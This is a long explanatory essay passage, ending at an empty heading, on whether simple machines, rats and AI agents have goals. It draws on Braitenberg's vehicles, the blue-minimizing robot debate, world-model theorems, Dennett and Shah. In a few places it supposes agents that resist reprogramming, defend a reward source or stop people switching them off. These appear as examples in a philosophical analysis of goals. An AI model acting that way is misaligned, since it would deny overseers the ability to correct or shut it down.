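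Suppose *v0* is 20 cm per second, *k* is 2 cm per second for each unit of reading, and the wheels are 10 cm apart. With a reading of 5 on the left and 3 on the right, the left wheel runs at 10 cm per second and the right at 14. The cart moves forward at 12 cm per second and turns left at 2 × (5 − 3)/10 = 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second. It stops moving forward when the average reading is 20/2 = 10.

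Suppose also that the reading is 10 when the light is 20 cm straight ahead, and that it falls with the square of the distance. At 40 cm the reading is 2.5 and the cart moves at 15 cm per second. At 21 cm the reading is about 9.1 and the speed is just under 2 cm per second. Near the stopping point, the cart's speed is roughly proportional to the distance left, so it closes the gap much as the thermostat does.

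The cart does not correct every disturbance, though. If someone drags it back to 30 cm, it returns. If someone pushes it forward to 10 cm, the formula gives a negative speed. A cart with reversible motors would back away, but Braitenberg's carts only go forward, so this one stays where it is. If it starts facing away from the light, with sensors that only detect light from ahead, it drives off in a straight line at full speed.

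Similar equations hold for the other carts with two sensors, if each wheel of Vehicle 2 runs at *k* times the reading that reaches it:

| Vehicle | Turning rate | Forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2a, "fear" | −k(sL − sR)/d | k(sL + sR)/2 |
| 2b, "aggression" | k(sL − sR)/d | k(sL + sR)/2 |
| 3a, "love" | k(sL − sR)/d | v0 − k(sL + sR)/2 |
| 3b, "exploration" | −k(sL − sR)/d | v0 − k(sL + sR)/2 |

"Love" and "aggression" have the same steering rule. They differ only in whether the cart slows down or speeds up as it gets closer to the light, yet an onlooker sees two opposite emotions. Even the people who build these machines disagree about the names. *MAVRIC*, an overview of a robot that George Mobus and Paul Fisher developed, labels its diagram of Braitenberg's aggressive cart "Love" because the cart moves toward the light. Both names fit the cart's path, so observing the path can't establish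 that either is correct.

### A lamp taped over the sensors

The lamp in this example is an illustration invented here, not one of Braitenberg's experiments. Suppose someone tapes a small lamp over both sensors of the "love" vehicle, so that each reading goes up by the same amount, *a*, and the sensors can still pick up light from the room. The extra amount cancels out of the turning rate:

k[(sL + a) − (sR + a)] / d = k(sL − sR) / d

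Adding *a* to both readings lowers the forward speed by *k* times *a*. If *a* is 4, the readings of 5 and 3 become 9 and 7. The wheels run at 2 and 6 cm per second, so the cart turns at the same 0.4 radians per second as before but moves forward at only 4 cm per second instead of 12. It therefore turns more sharply for each centimetre it travels, and with a weak lamp it points itself at the room's light within a shorter distance. But it stops too soon, at about 26 cm from the room's light instead of 20, because that light now has to supply a reading of only 6.

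If *a* is 10, the lamp alone stops both wheels. The cart then neither moves nor turns wherever someone puts it down, even in a dark room.

The example assumes that each added unit of light raises a sensor's reading by the same amount. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* warns that a real light sensor may respond logarithmically, so that each doubling of the light adds the same amount to the reading. If two such sensors receive 8 and 2 units of light, their readings might be 3 and 1, a difference of 2. Adding 8 units of light to each would raise the readings to 4 and about 3.3, reducing the difference to about 0.7. On a cart with these sensors, the lamp would weaken the steering as well as the forward motion.

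The cart with the strong lamp looks much like a constantly stimulated wirehead, such as Owen Jennison in his armchair. It receives a signal that normally accompanies arrival, though it has not arrived, and it sits in the state of rest that it would otherwise reach only near a light.

But a wirehead has a reward or pleasure system, and this cart has nothing that scores how well it is doing. A high reading only slows its wheels. With the same lamp attached, the "aggressive" vehicle, whose wheels speed up as the reading rises, races across the dark room at 20 cm per second. The reading is equally high in both carts, so if a high reading amounted to satisfaction, both would be satisfied, even though one is standing still and the other is racing around. It is simpler to say that the lamp produces a misleading sensor reading, just as a candle under a thermostat can shut off the heating in a cold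 house.

The cart also never turned toward the lamp before somebody attached it, and nothing in its wiring would make it protect the lamp. If someone starts to peel off the tape, the cart does nothing. A rat at least presses a lever to get its current.

Once the lamp is gone, the cart drives off, and if it comes across another light in front of it, it stops there. On one description, the cart's target was always an average reading of 10, which the lamp supplied and the cart restored as soon as it could. On another, its target was a position near a light, and the lamp kept it away. Both descriptions fit even though we know everything about the inside of the cart, so looking inside the rat at the lever may not settle whether its target was current or food. If the reading is the cart's target because the wheels respond to nothing else, then no creature could have a target outside its own nervous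 system, since its muscles respond to the outside world only through its senses.

### Do the vehicles have goals?

The "love" vehicle meets many of the criteria for having goals in a behavioural theory. It has some plasticity and persistence, though it fails when it faces the wrong way. Unlike the ball in the bowl, it supplies its own energy and has an internal mechanism. It also steers by feedback throughout its approach, since its movements change its sensor readings, which in turn change how it moves.

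Rosenkind also describes an experiment by Anil Seth (1998), who simulated carts of this kind with two batteries, one for food and one for water, and sensors for food, water and traps. The sensors acted directly on the wheels. Over 430 generations, simulated evolution shaped how each sensor reading affected the wheel speeds, favouring carts that kept both batteries charged and avoided traps. The evolved carts prioritised one need over another, took opportunities as they arose and did not dither. Nobody chose their wiring, which weakens the objection that a machine's goals belong to its designer. Seth did choose what counted as success, but natural selection plays a similar role for animals, and nobody concludes that their hunger belongs to natural selection.

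The words onlookers use can suggest a goal that is not there. Of the four carts, "Explorer" has the weakest claim to a target, though its name, the most ambitious of Braitenberg's early ones, implies a search for something better. It slows down near a light, turns away and speeds up again, and the one position where it might rest is so unstable that any nudge would dislodge it. If there is a better light nearby, the cart will turn away from that too.

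The "love" vehicle also doesn't look for a light it has lost. If someone switches the lamp off when the cart is halfway there, the cart continues at full speed in the direction it is facing and passes the lamp. A dog running to its owner would stop and look around if the owner disappeared. The cart has no inner state that stands for the lamp when the lamp is dark, so nothing in it could guide a search.

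The cart stops at a reading of 10, but unlike a thermostat, it does not store that setting in any of its parts. The 10 is the dark speed divided by the strength of the wires. This difference matters less than it seems, because a dial that changed the dark speed would move the stopping point, just as a thermostat's dial changes the temperature. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* calls it "a little presumptuous" to say that a furnace has the goal of keeping a house warm, and suggests saying instead that the furnace acts so as to bring its error signal to zero. The notes still defend the language of goals because it is so useful for communication.

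The "love" vehicle therefore has a target, while the explorer barely has one, and neither contains anything that represents a target. Two people who agree about all of the "love" vehicle's wiring and movements may still disagree about whether it has a goal, only because they disagree about whether a goal requires a representation.

### What prediction adds

The later vehicles do have inner states that stand for things not yet present. Vehicle 5 has simple logical units that can count and remember. By Vehicle 6, the builder is copying carts carelessly and those that destroy themselves drop out, so natural selection has partly shaped the survivors' wiring and nobody knows exactly what it is. Braitenberg then invents two kinds of wire. Mnemotrix strengthens the connection between elements active at the same time, so the cart comes to associate things that occur together. Ergotrix does the same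 for elements active one after the other, so the cart can learn that one event follows another.

Vehicle 13 uses these sequences to predict. After it has repeatedly seen a ball roll across a table and drop off the edge, it "sees" the ball fall before the ball gets there, and acts on the expected event. It also compares its predictions with its sensor readings. If the two differ sharply, it shuts the predictor off and relies on its senses. An older part of its brain, which Braitenberg calls Darwinian, responds to events that matter for survival and makes the predictor rehearse the rare, decisive ones. Shalizi compares this to David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions.

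In *A Temporal Pattern Predictor for Virtual Characters*, Rosenkind, Arnold and Winstanley built a working version of the predictor. It replays a learned sequence faster than the original events, so it works as a forecast, but it loses the timing between them. In a simulated chase where the target moved faster than the pursuer, the pursuer got closer when it steered by the target's predicted position than by its sensed one. The result depended heavily on tuning, however, and the experimenters decided when the pursuer should use the prediction, which Braitenberg's vehicle is supposed to decide for itself.

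Vehicle 14 adds a preference. When the predictor produces several equally likely continuations, the Darwinian part picks the most favourable, and the cart acts on that one. Braitenberg calls this "optimism" and, according to Shalizi, argues that it is adaptive because it tends to be self-fulfilling.

These additions deal with some of the objections to the "love" vehicle. A cart that has learned where a lamp leads can still act on what it expects to find there if the lamp goes out. When the taped lamp stops the "love" vehicle in the wrong place, only an onlooker can tell that something has gone wrong. Vehicle 13 can register a mistake itself because it contains both an expectation and the means of checking it.

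Even so, choosing the best prediction is not quite the same as choosing an action for its result. A planner predicts what would happen if it went left or right and compares the outcomes. Vehicle 14 settles on a pleasant expectation and behaves as though it were coming true. If it expects food further down a corridor, it keeps going and may find some, but its behaviour can't affect whether the rain stops when it expects it to. To plan, it would need to distinguish the predictions that depend on its own movements from those that don't.

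Vehicle 14 has a part that ranks events as better or worse, which a wirehead needs and the "love" vehicle lacks. Suppose someone sets this part to rate every prediction as equally excellent. The vehicle could still predict, but it would otherwise be like the agent that assigns 100 to every outcome. Now suppose the part works normally except in one corner of the room, where a hidden transmitter makes it respond as if something wonderful had happened. After a few accidental visits, the vehicle could learn the sequence of events that leads to the corner. It would pick that sequence whenever it was as likely as any other, and so begin to behave like a self-stimulating wirehead.

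It might also defend the transmitter, though not reliably. If a hand had always appeared just before the signal stopped, the cart would predict the loss when it next saw the hand, and the Darwinian part might trigger whatever response it has to bad events. But if the hand had switched the signal off only half the time, the signal staying on and stopping would be equally likely predictions, and the cart would choose the first and do nothing about the hand.

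## Do agents that only follow heuristics have goals?

Braitenberg's "love" vehicle has a target, but its wiring amounts to a heuristic of slowing the wheel on the side where the light is stronger. The rat at the lever may be following a heuristic too. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander argued that such an agent has no goal, however purposeful it looks.

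### The robot that shoots at blue

Alexander's robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera round and measures the colour of what is in view. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at that part of the scene and moves on. Its program does nothing else, but someone watching it would probably conclude that it exists to eliminate blue things. It might be a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells stained with blue dye, or a weapon against terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

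Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, and the beam passes through. An agent trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector.

Next, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot doesn't resist unless that person is wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. It doesn't remove the lens or correct for it, because its program has no instruction to do either.

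Alexander concludes that the robot minimises nothing and is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". We could still attribute a more complicated goal to it, such as minimising whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms to a formula until it passes through every data point and no longer predicts anything new.

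The purpose in the story belongs to the designer. If the US Department of Homeland Security built the robot to kill terrorists in blue uniforms, killing them was the department's goal. The department would mind about the hologram and the lens, and would presumably recall a robot that wasted its shots. Alexander calls the goal a "lost purpose" once it has become code, because the rule includes only the parts of the purpose that the designer thought to write down.

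He also imagines adding a module with human-level intelligence that can watch what the robot does but can't read its program. The module might decide that it is on a quest against blue, and feel ashamed when the lens makes it shoot at yellow. Even if it learns exactly how holograms work, the robot will still fire at the hologram. One reader objected that the module should conclude that it has no control over its body, not that it cares about blue. Either way, knowledge of the world doesn't give the robot a goal if that knowledge doesn't affect what it does.

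Another reader, Richard Kennaway, thought the robot did have a goal. He argued that knowing its program doesn't abolish the goal any more than knowing that it consists of atoms does. He described the robot as a control system like a thermostat, which controls the number of blue objects, has a setting of zero and uses the laser to reduce the gap. He said the department has a goal too, but that this doesn't cancel the robot's. On his view, a blue object that the laser can't destroy is only a disturbance too strong for the system to correct.

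Alexander replied that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects, and that a real goal stays the same when the context changes. The blue-shooting robot would let a hacker reprogram it to make cars, but a robot that aimed to kill terrorists would stop the hacker, because the change would leave more terrorists alive.

Alexander and Kennaway were partly disagreeing about what "goal" means. Alexander accepted that the robot has goals in Kennaway's sense, and said he would then claim only that they depend on context and that the robot can't reflect on them. His hacker example also sets a very high standard for having a goal. A cat hunting a mouse wouldn't fight off a vet to stop an injection from ending its interest in mice, because it doesn't know what the injection does. To protect a goal from being changed, an agent needs self-knowledge as well as the goal. The hologram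 example is a fairer test because an agent can pass it just by acting on what it knows about the results of firing.

### A planner with the wrong picture of the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and the founder of LessWrong, thought the robot was deficient because it has no model of the world and so cannot predict the results of its choices. Wei Dai, another contributor, imagined a robot that has such a model. Dai's robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. It behaves just like Alexander's robot, and it fires at the hologram because it expects that to work. But the world is not a flat grid of coloured cells, so it is hard to say what this robot wants.

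One answer in the discussion was that the robot wants fewer blue cells in the world as its current model describes it, which may not correspond to any coherent goal in the real world. Someone else pointed out that the robot could reduce the blue in its grid just as well by altering its camera, unless its preferences require the grid to match reality.

Altering the camera would be a form of wireheading, and Alexander's original robot would never do it on purpose. He observed that a robot whose goal was to minimise its own perception of blue would fire once, at its own camera, and then stay still until somebody turned it off. The original robot might accidentally hit itself if it met a blue-tinted mirror. An agent that deliberately wireheads itself must have some preference about its signal and a way to predict what will change it, and a robot with one fixed rule has neither.

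The contributor steven0461 thought that nobody needs to know what Dai's robot really wants, least of all the robot. People are different because they have additional structure and can be asked what they want. Someone whose picture of the world was badly wrong might say that they had some guesses about what they wanted, but would rather defer to a wiser version of themselves. Another participant summarized this as the view that our values come from being philosophers, not from being consequentialists (agents that choose actions for their expected results). On this view, people's values might differ enormously, since philosophical intuitions vary more between people than basic desires do.

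A good objection to this is that what people say about their wants is evidence of their goals only if saying or thinking it can change what they do. Suppose a robot answers the question well, asks us to consult a kinder and better-informed version of itself, and then goes back to shooting at blue. Its speech has no more effect on the laser than the bolted-on module did. An agent may also have goals without being able to answer questions about them, as a dog may when it looks for its owner.

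### When a result explains an action

In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggested a way to distinguish an agent's goals from the other causes of its actions. On his account, a fact about the outcome is a goal behind an action to the extent that the way the fact depends on the action explains why the agent took it.

Suppose *A* is firing the laser and *O* is the amount of blue in the room. Firing reduces the blue if the target is solid, but not if it is a hologram. Alexander's robot fires in both cases, so the dependence of *O* on *A* doesn't explain the firing. An agent that understood holograms would shoot only the solid object, and its behaviour would be hard to explain without mentioning what firing does to the blue.

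The proposal also rules out saying that the robot's goal is simply to fire at blue things. The action could be its own goal only if the dependence of *A* on *A* explained *A*, and Nesov considered that dependence too trivial to explain anything. Nesov was tentative about the whole proposal and later reported that a draft of a fuller account was no good.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a similar but more formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent who performs an act intends an outcome if the agent would not have performed the act had it made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. The definition works out what the agent would have done by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. A rule-follower may not be maximising anything, so we can't use the definition to determine whether it has intentions.

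Nesov's proposal has its own difficulty, because a dependence can explain an action through the action's history. The department wrote the rule because shooting at blue would kill terrorists, so that dependence explains why the robot fires, but only through the department's choice of rule. Similarly, a rat may habitually press a lever because pressing brought current in the past. To know whether the goal belongs to the rat, we have to ask whether its behaviour would change now if it learned that pressing no longer brought current.

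### Reflex agents and predicting agents

The standard artificial intelligence textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, similarly distinguishes simple reflex agents from goal-based agents in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*. A simple reflex agent acts on its current input alone, using condition-action rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". Another textbook's chapter, *Stimulus–Response Agents*, mentions Braitenberg's machines as examples of much the same type. A goal-based agent has a model of how the world changes and what its own actions do, and a description of the situations it should bring about. A goal-based taxi brakes because it predicts that the car in front will slow down and that only braking will avoid a collision.

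In ordinary traffic, the two taxis may drive identically. When it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can update its information about its brakes, which changes all the relevant behaviour. To adapt the reflex taxi, someone would have to rewrite many of its rules. Its rules about where to turn also work for only one destination.

Russell and Norvig also describe an intermediate type of agent, which has a world model but still acts by rule. A taxi might compare each camera image with the previous one to tell whether a pair of red lights has just come on, then apply the same braking rule as before. So an agent can have a world model without being goal-based, just as Braitenberg's Vehicle 14 can predict without comparing the results of different actions.

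A reflex agent can still do its job well. One of the textbook's examples is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. Russell and Norvig count this program as rational, although it doesn't represent its utility function. But it can fail when conditions change. If it loses its location sensor and always moves left when its square is clean, it may push against the left-hand wall for ever. Tossing a coin to choose a direction would get it to the other square in two steps on average, but it still wouldn't be working out where to go.

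### Do enough heuristics add up to a goal?

Some people think that humans are also bundles of heuristics, each triggered by its own context. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a later essay from the same online community, starts from the common saying that humans are "adaptation executors" rather than utility optimisers. If that is right, and executing rules is incompatible with having goals, then nobody has goals. Anyone who finds this absurd has to accept that some bundles of heuristics have goals, and explain how they differ from the robot.

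Alexander was sympathetic to the view of humans as bundles. In the discussion of his essay, he suggested that when someone says they went to a sandwich shop "because it's low calorie", processes they can't observe may have made the choice, and they may have come up with the reason afterwards. He added that when a surgeon makes a patient's arm move by stimulating the motor cortex, the patient often claims to have had an itch. He gave no source for this, and a reader pointed out that nobody thinks they chose to kick when a doctor taps their knee. Even if people invent reasons for some of their movements, their plans may still sometimes guide what they do.

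An agent that only follows rules may need far more of them to reach many destinations than to reach one. Suppose a town has 100 road junctions. A taxi that always goes to the station needs 99 rules, one for each of the other junctions. A taxi that can go from any junction to any other needs 100 × 99 = 9,900. A planner can do the same with one map and a method of searching it. If a bridge closes, the planner only has to delete one road from its map, but hundreds of the second taxi's rules may now be wrong.

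A big enough rulebook could in principle match any planner, at least over a limited time, but it soon becomes impossible to store. Russell and Norvig calculate that a complete table of responses for chess would need at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real agent that handles that much variety must produce its responses in some more compact way.

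*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* measures this kind of compactness. It compares the length of the shortest program that produces an agent's behaviour with the length of the simplest description of that behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. The difference, apart from a constant, is the agent's "telos". As a made-up example, suppose the shortest program for a strong chess player takes 50,000 bits, while "win at chess", plus whatever is needed to specify this player's way of winning, takes 3,000. The player's telos is then about 47,000 bits. A pocket calculator's telos is close to zero, because the only goal that fits its behaviour is to give the answers it gives, and that goal takes as long to state as the procedure. The essay places humans somewhere in between.

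Alexander's robot would score low. "Reduce the amount of blue" is a short description, but it gets the robot's behaviour wrong in the hologram and lens cases, and adding those exceptions would make it about as long as the robot's program. The agent that has edited itself to assign 100 to every outcome also scores low. Its utility function is very short, but every possible behaviour satisfies it equally well, so we have to describe the agent's actual behaviour separately and end up saving nothing.

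Nobody can calculate a telos exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given thing. The measure also underrates incompetent agents. A forgetful man who is clearly trying to get home may take several wrong turns, and each one lengthens the description of him as pursuing a goal. Still, the measure suggests that having a goal doesn't depend on the number of heuristics. A small set of heuristics that all lead to the same place from many starting points has something in common that a list of the rules would leave out, which a thousand unrelated reflexes would not have.

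### What a capable rule-follower must contain

If a taxi's 9,900 rules are correct, a passenger could reconstruct the map by asking for one destination after another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for a much wider class of agents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is still ambiguous. Here it means an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, will lead to each possible next state.

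The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, always has at least two actions available and can see which state it is in. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences, and responds with actions. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, but it does require that for every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

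The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a lever delivers current 70 percent of the time, and someone offers the agent two tasks. It can press 100 times and get current at most *k* times, or press 100 times and get current more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one or the other. If *k* is 40, a competent agent picks "more than 40". If *k* is 90, it picks "at most 90". A perfect agent switches at 70, so by varying *k* and noting where the choice changes, an observer can read off the probability without looking inside the agent. Repeating this for every state and action yields a model of the whole environment. If the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

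√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when *n* is 101 and 0.0075 when *n* is 10,001. When *n* is 2, the formula gives 0.75, which is too large to be useful. A long sequence keeps the limit low even for a very incompetent agent. With a δ of 0.9 and an *n* of 10,001, it is only about 0.022.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

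Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, so the agent may act at random and may be unable to see which state it is in. For agents that act at random, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal would achieve at least half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that choices between just two sequences are enough for agents that don't act at random.

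These results weaken the contrast between following heuristics and having a world model. A bundle of heuristics that performs well enough on enough long tasks contains a world model, even if nobody designed it to. People manage many unfamiliar tasks, so even if they are bundles of heuristics, it doesn't follow that they lack a model of the world. But the theorem is about information that an observer can extract from behaviour. As Richens and colleagues make clear, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. It also doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own, because the observer supplies the goals.

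It also doesn't apply to Alexander's robot, which nobody can ask to do anything else. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent need not contain any information about the probabilities if it is short-sighted, meaning that all its goals concern only the result of its next action. Suppose one lever sometimes delivers current and another never does. An agent whose goal is to get current immediately should press the first lever whether it works 10 percent of the time or 90 percent, so its choice doesn't reveal which.

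### Two rats and a blocked path

Blocking the path to a lever could distinguish two rats that press it equally often, one because it follows a fixed rule and the other because it expects to receive current. Suppose the lever is at the end of a passage, and the first rat's rule is to run down the passage and press. Before the experiment, both rats had explored a side tunnel to the lever but had no reason to use it.

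One morning a wall blocks the passage. The first rat runs up to it and stops, or wanders about. It may find the lever again by chance, just as the vacuum cleaner reaches the other square by tossing a coin. The second rat turns round and takes the tunnel at the first attempt. It has never received current by going that way, so it has not learned a rule for doing so from past rewards. The best explanation is that it knows where the tunnel leads and is taking it to get the current.

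A third rat might have a long list of rules, including one for walls and one for tunnels, and an observer could easily mistake it for the second rat. This is Braitenberg's problem of guessing the wiring from the behaviour. The observer can tell the two rats apart by repeatedly changing the route in ways the list is unlikely to cover. Psychologists also have tests that separate habits from actions aimed at an outcome without relying on detours.

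The first rat resembles the blue-shooting robot. The current explains why the rat has its rule, as the terrorists explain why the robot has its program, but the rat need not be aiming at the current when it runs. The comparison is not exact, because the department finished its work when it wrote the program, whereas the current keeps maintaining the rat's habit, which will probably fade if the current stops for good. Kennaway could say that the first rat has a goal because its pressing normally restores the current, while Alexander could say that it has only a behaviour. They would disagree much less about the second rat, though it might still fail the hacker test by letting someone remove its electrode.

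The second rat may not be a general agent. If it knows only one cage and can pursue only one outcome, the theorem guarantees nothing about what the rat contains, and the detour is better evidence of a goal than the theorem could provide. A human wirehead probably has more general abilities. A current addict who cares only about the droud may still know how to rewire a socket, earn money and mislead a doctor. The theorem concerns the range of goals an agent could achieve if it had them, and an addict can lose interest in nearly all of those goals without losing the ability to achieve them.

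For a constantly stimulated wirehead, sitting still works as well as any plan until something threatens the supply. Protecting the supply takes several steps, so a wirehead that did it well in many circumstances would need to know a good deal about the world. It might still overlook rare dangers. If the chance of a power cut on a given day is one in a thousand, for a δ of 0.1 and an *n* of 101 the theorem allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A wirehead that competent could still treat a power cut as impossible and therefore keep no spare battery, however much it wanted the current to continue.

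## Are goals in the entity or in the observer's description?

An observer who saw a rat turn back from a blocked passage and take a side tunnel to the lever would probably say that the rat wanted the current. That description might state a fact about the rat, or it might only be a convenient way to predict its behavior. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such a description can be both true and useful for prediction.

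### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, which is how a cook can predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and predict that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires.

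People who play chess against a computer predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, so the player can ignore the rest. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

This seems to count too many things as having beliefs and desires. Suppose we say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

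Robert Nozick raised a different objection, that perhaps we have goals only from the point of view of less clever observers. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in our bodies would not need the intentional stance to predict us. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have placed the order with countless different finger movements or vibrations of the vocal cords, with the same effect on the market. Martians who predicted the particles but didn't notice this would have missed a real pattern. "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", Dennett writes, but whether its predictions come true is an objective matter. Sometimes two sets of beliefs and desires predict a confused person's behavior equally well, and Dennett thinks there is then no fact about which set is right.

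The reply is convincing about the pattern, but it makes having a goal too easy for some views of what goals are. Dennett mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by supposing that lightning looks for the best way to the ground, and he accepts that the strategy works even there, at least a little. Anyone who thinks a goal must be something inside a creature that helps to cause its behaviour will want a stricter test.

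Dennett does consider a device's internals when he asks what a thermostat's states are about. The thermostat we might describe as believing the room is too cold has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about this boiler only because someone attached it to this boiler. Suppose we add an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes the mechanism harder to reuse on a water tank. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

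This suggests a way to think about whether the rat at the lever is after current or food. An electrode changes what drives the reward system, much as new wiring changes what a thermostat controls. If the reward system were as simple as a thermostat, its activity would now be about current, and the rat would be making no mistake. But the reward system is also linked to taste, smell, hunger and the memory of where food is, and the electrode leaves most of these links in place. The richer the links, the stronger the case that the system's activity is still about food and that the current misleads the rat.

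### A goal for every twitch

The lectern shows how easy it is to invent a goal after the fact. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that we can do the same for any behaviour. Every behaviour maximises some utility function, he argued, so maximising one doesn't show that an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah was objecting to the use of "coherence arguments" to conclude that a very capable AI must have goals. According to these arguments, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is following a strategy that some other strategy would beat. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* acknowledges that others had made Shah's observation before him.

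The standard example is a robot that only twitches. If it twitches left, right, right, it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. There is such a function for each of the eight possible sequences of three twitches, so someone who knows only that the robot maximises one of these functions can't predict even the first twitch.

If a robot wanted to twitch as often as possible, we could predict that it would look after its battery and try to stop people from switching it off, which a robot that merely twitches would not do.

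Attributing a goal to something is informative, then, only if the goal predicts behavior that we didn't use to infer it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah looks for such predictions in new circumstances. One program plays noughts and crosses by searching through continuations for the best move, and another looks up each move in a complete table. They play identically. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second keeps making rows and loses to almost anyone. Someone who thought the first program was trying to win could have predicted how it would play under the new rules.

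The reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* adds the condition that attributing a goal to a system must predict its behaviour with less calculation, or with a shorter program, than describing its mechanism does. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as one that models the whole world and works out which twitch would maximise the robot's peculiar utility function, and it is shorter. This condition resembles the "telos" measure, but whether a goal saves calculation depends on who is calculating. Shah replied that many of his relatives can't model a laptop any better than by assuming it is pursuing some goal, and that this is no reason to fear laptops.

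*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a condition for having goals that depends less on the observer's ignorance. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations. Probably no single physiological explanation covers all and only these cases, but the goal of getting food unites them. By this standard, a thermostat has a much weaker claim to a goal, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A rat that has only ever pressed one lever in one box also has a much weaker claim.

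### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between goals and mechanisms into a calculation. They define a device by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a utility function that it tries to maximise, with occasional slips. The observer begins by giving the two kinds of explanation equal probability and then updates by Bayes' rule:

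P(agent) = A / (A + D)

*A* is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. *D* is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation compared describing it as a device, which could respond only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, with describing it as an agent that wanted to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more likely by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more likely by over 900 to one. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because few device rules would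 have got it there at all. When it followed the walls, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explained its movement better than a desire to avoid them, which is how an onlooker might have described it.

An entirely reactive system can also count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal take about equally long to state.

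The rat at the lever can also be a borderline case. Suppose that only the left of two levers delivers current, and the rat presses it 20 times out of 20. The agent explanation leaves open how often the rat will press the wrong lever. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of 20 correct presses is 1/21. The device explanation leaves open how strongly the rat's rule favours the left lever, and if every strength is equally likely beforehand, the probability of the 20 presses is again 1/21. An observer who started out giving each explanation a 50 percent chance still does, and further presses of the left lever won't change that.

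Now suppose a light marks the live lever, appearing ten times on the left and ten times on the right. If the rat always follows the light, the agent explanation still gives a probability of 1/21, because one goal covers all 20 presses. A device of the kind Orseau and colleagues describe needs a separate rule for each position of the light, so it gives 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. The observer should now be about 85 percent confident that the rat is an agent. However, a device with the single rule "press under the light" would make the two explanations tie again. The answer depends on which rules the observer counts as simple, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective.

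### Scoring a choice between two levers

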